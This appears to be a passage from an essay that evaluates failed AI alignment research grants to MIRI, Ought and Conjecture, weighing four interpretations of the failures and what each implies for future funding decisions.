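The simplest reading of these outcomes is that donors made long-shot bets and lost, as they should have expected to most of the time. This fits the early grants to MIRI well, because Open Philanthropy published its doubts beforehand. It fits the Ought grants less well, since the 2018 explanation lists no serious reservations. The funder didn't publish odds in either case, so a "nontrivial" chance could mean 2% or 20%, and someone who believed the higher figure has more to learn from the failure.

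Skeptics see these outcomes as evidence against speculative research itself, but the record is stronger evidence against working without outside criticism. Larks warned in a 2019 comparison that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. The 2016 review supports the skeptics' view of agent foundations, because the advisors had doubted in advance that it would be useful. But Ought, whose work was also speculative, published its experiments and changed them based on what it learned, while MIRI let few outsiders see its new research. Conjecture's early work on sparse autoencoders was speculative too, and other laboratories adopted the method.

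A third view is that good programs stopped too soon. This is most plausible for Ought, whose trials lasted less than two years and never tested a large tree of questions. It is harder to defend for agent foundations, which MIRI had worked on for eleven years. The outsider who drafted an open letter against closing that team argued that the theory should be ready when AI could help develop it, and AI systems have since become very good at mathematics. But supporters of almost any failed program can say that it needed more time. The claim would be more convincing if they named a result they expected and a date for it.

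MIRI's leaders take the most pessimistic view, that alignment is too hard for people to solve in the time available, and perhaps too hard at their present level of intelligence. The failures are consistent with this view but are far from proving it, because the programs tried only a few approaches, with perhaps 100 to 160 researcher-years of work in total, and an approach can also fail because it was a bad one. MIRI's leaders know their own research better than anyone, but they now ask donors to fund a campaign that depends on this conclusion, so donors should want evidence from other groups too.

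Each view leads to a different use for the next grant. Someone who sees the outcome as an ordinary lost bet would fund more long shots, and a skeptic would favor research with quick, public tests. Someone who thinks the work stopped early would pay the same researchers to continue, while a pessimist would pay for efforts to halt AI development. Funders can support more than one of these, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported Eisenstat's mathematics since 2024 and also supported MIRI's campaign in 2025.

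Coefficient Giving still accepts that many of its grants will fail, but it has a rule against funding a project when it is unsure what success would look like. That rule is stricter than the reasoning behind the 2016 grant, when Open Philanthropy counted it in MIRI's favor that its past benefits had been hard to predict. The new rule is general and not a verdict on Ought, MIRI or Conjecture. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 is not a verdict either, because it came from a donor rather than the grantmaker's staff, and MIRI had by then given up most of the research that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016.
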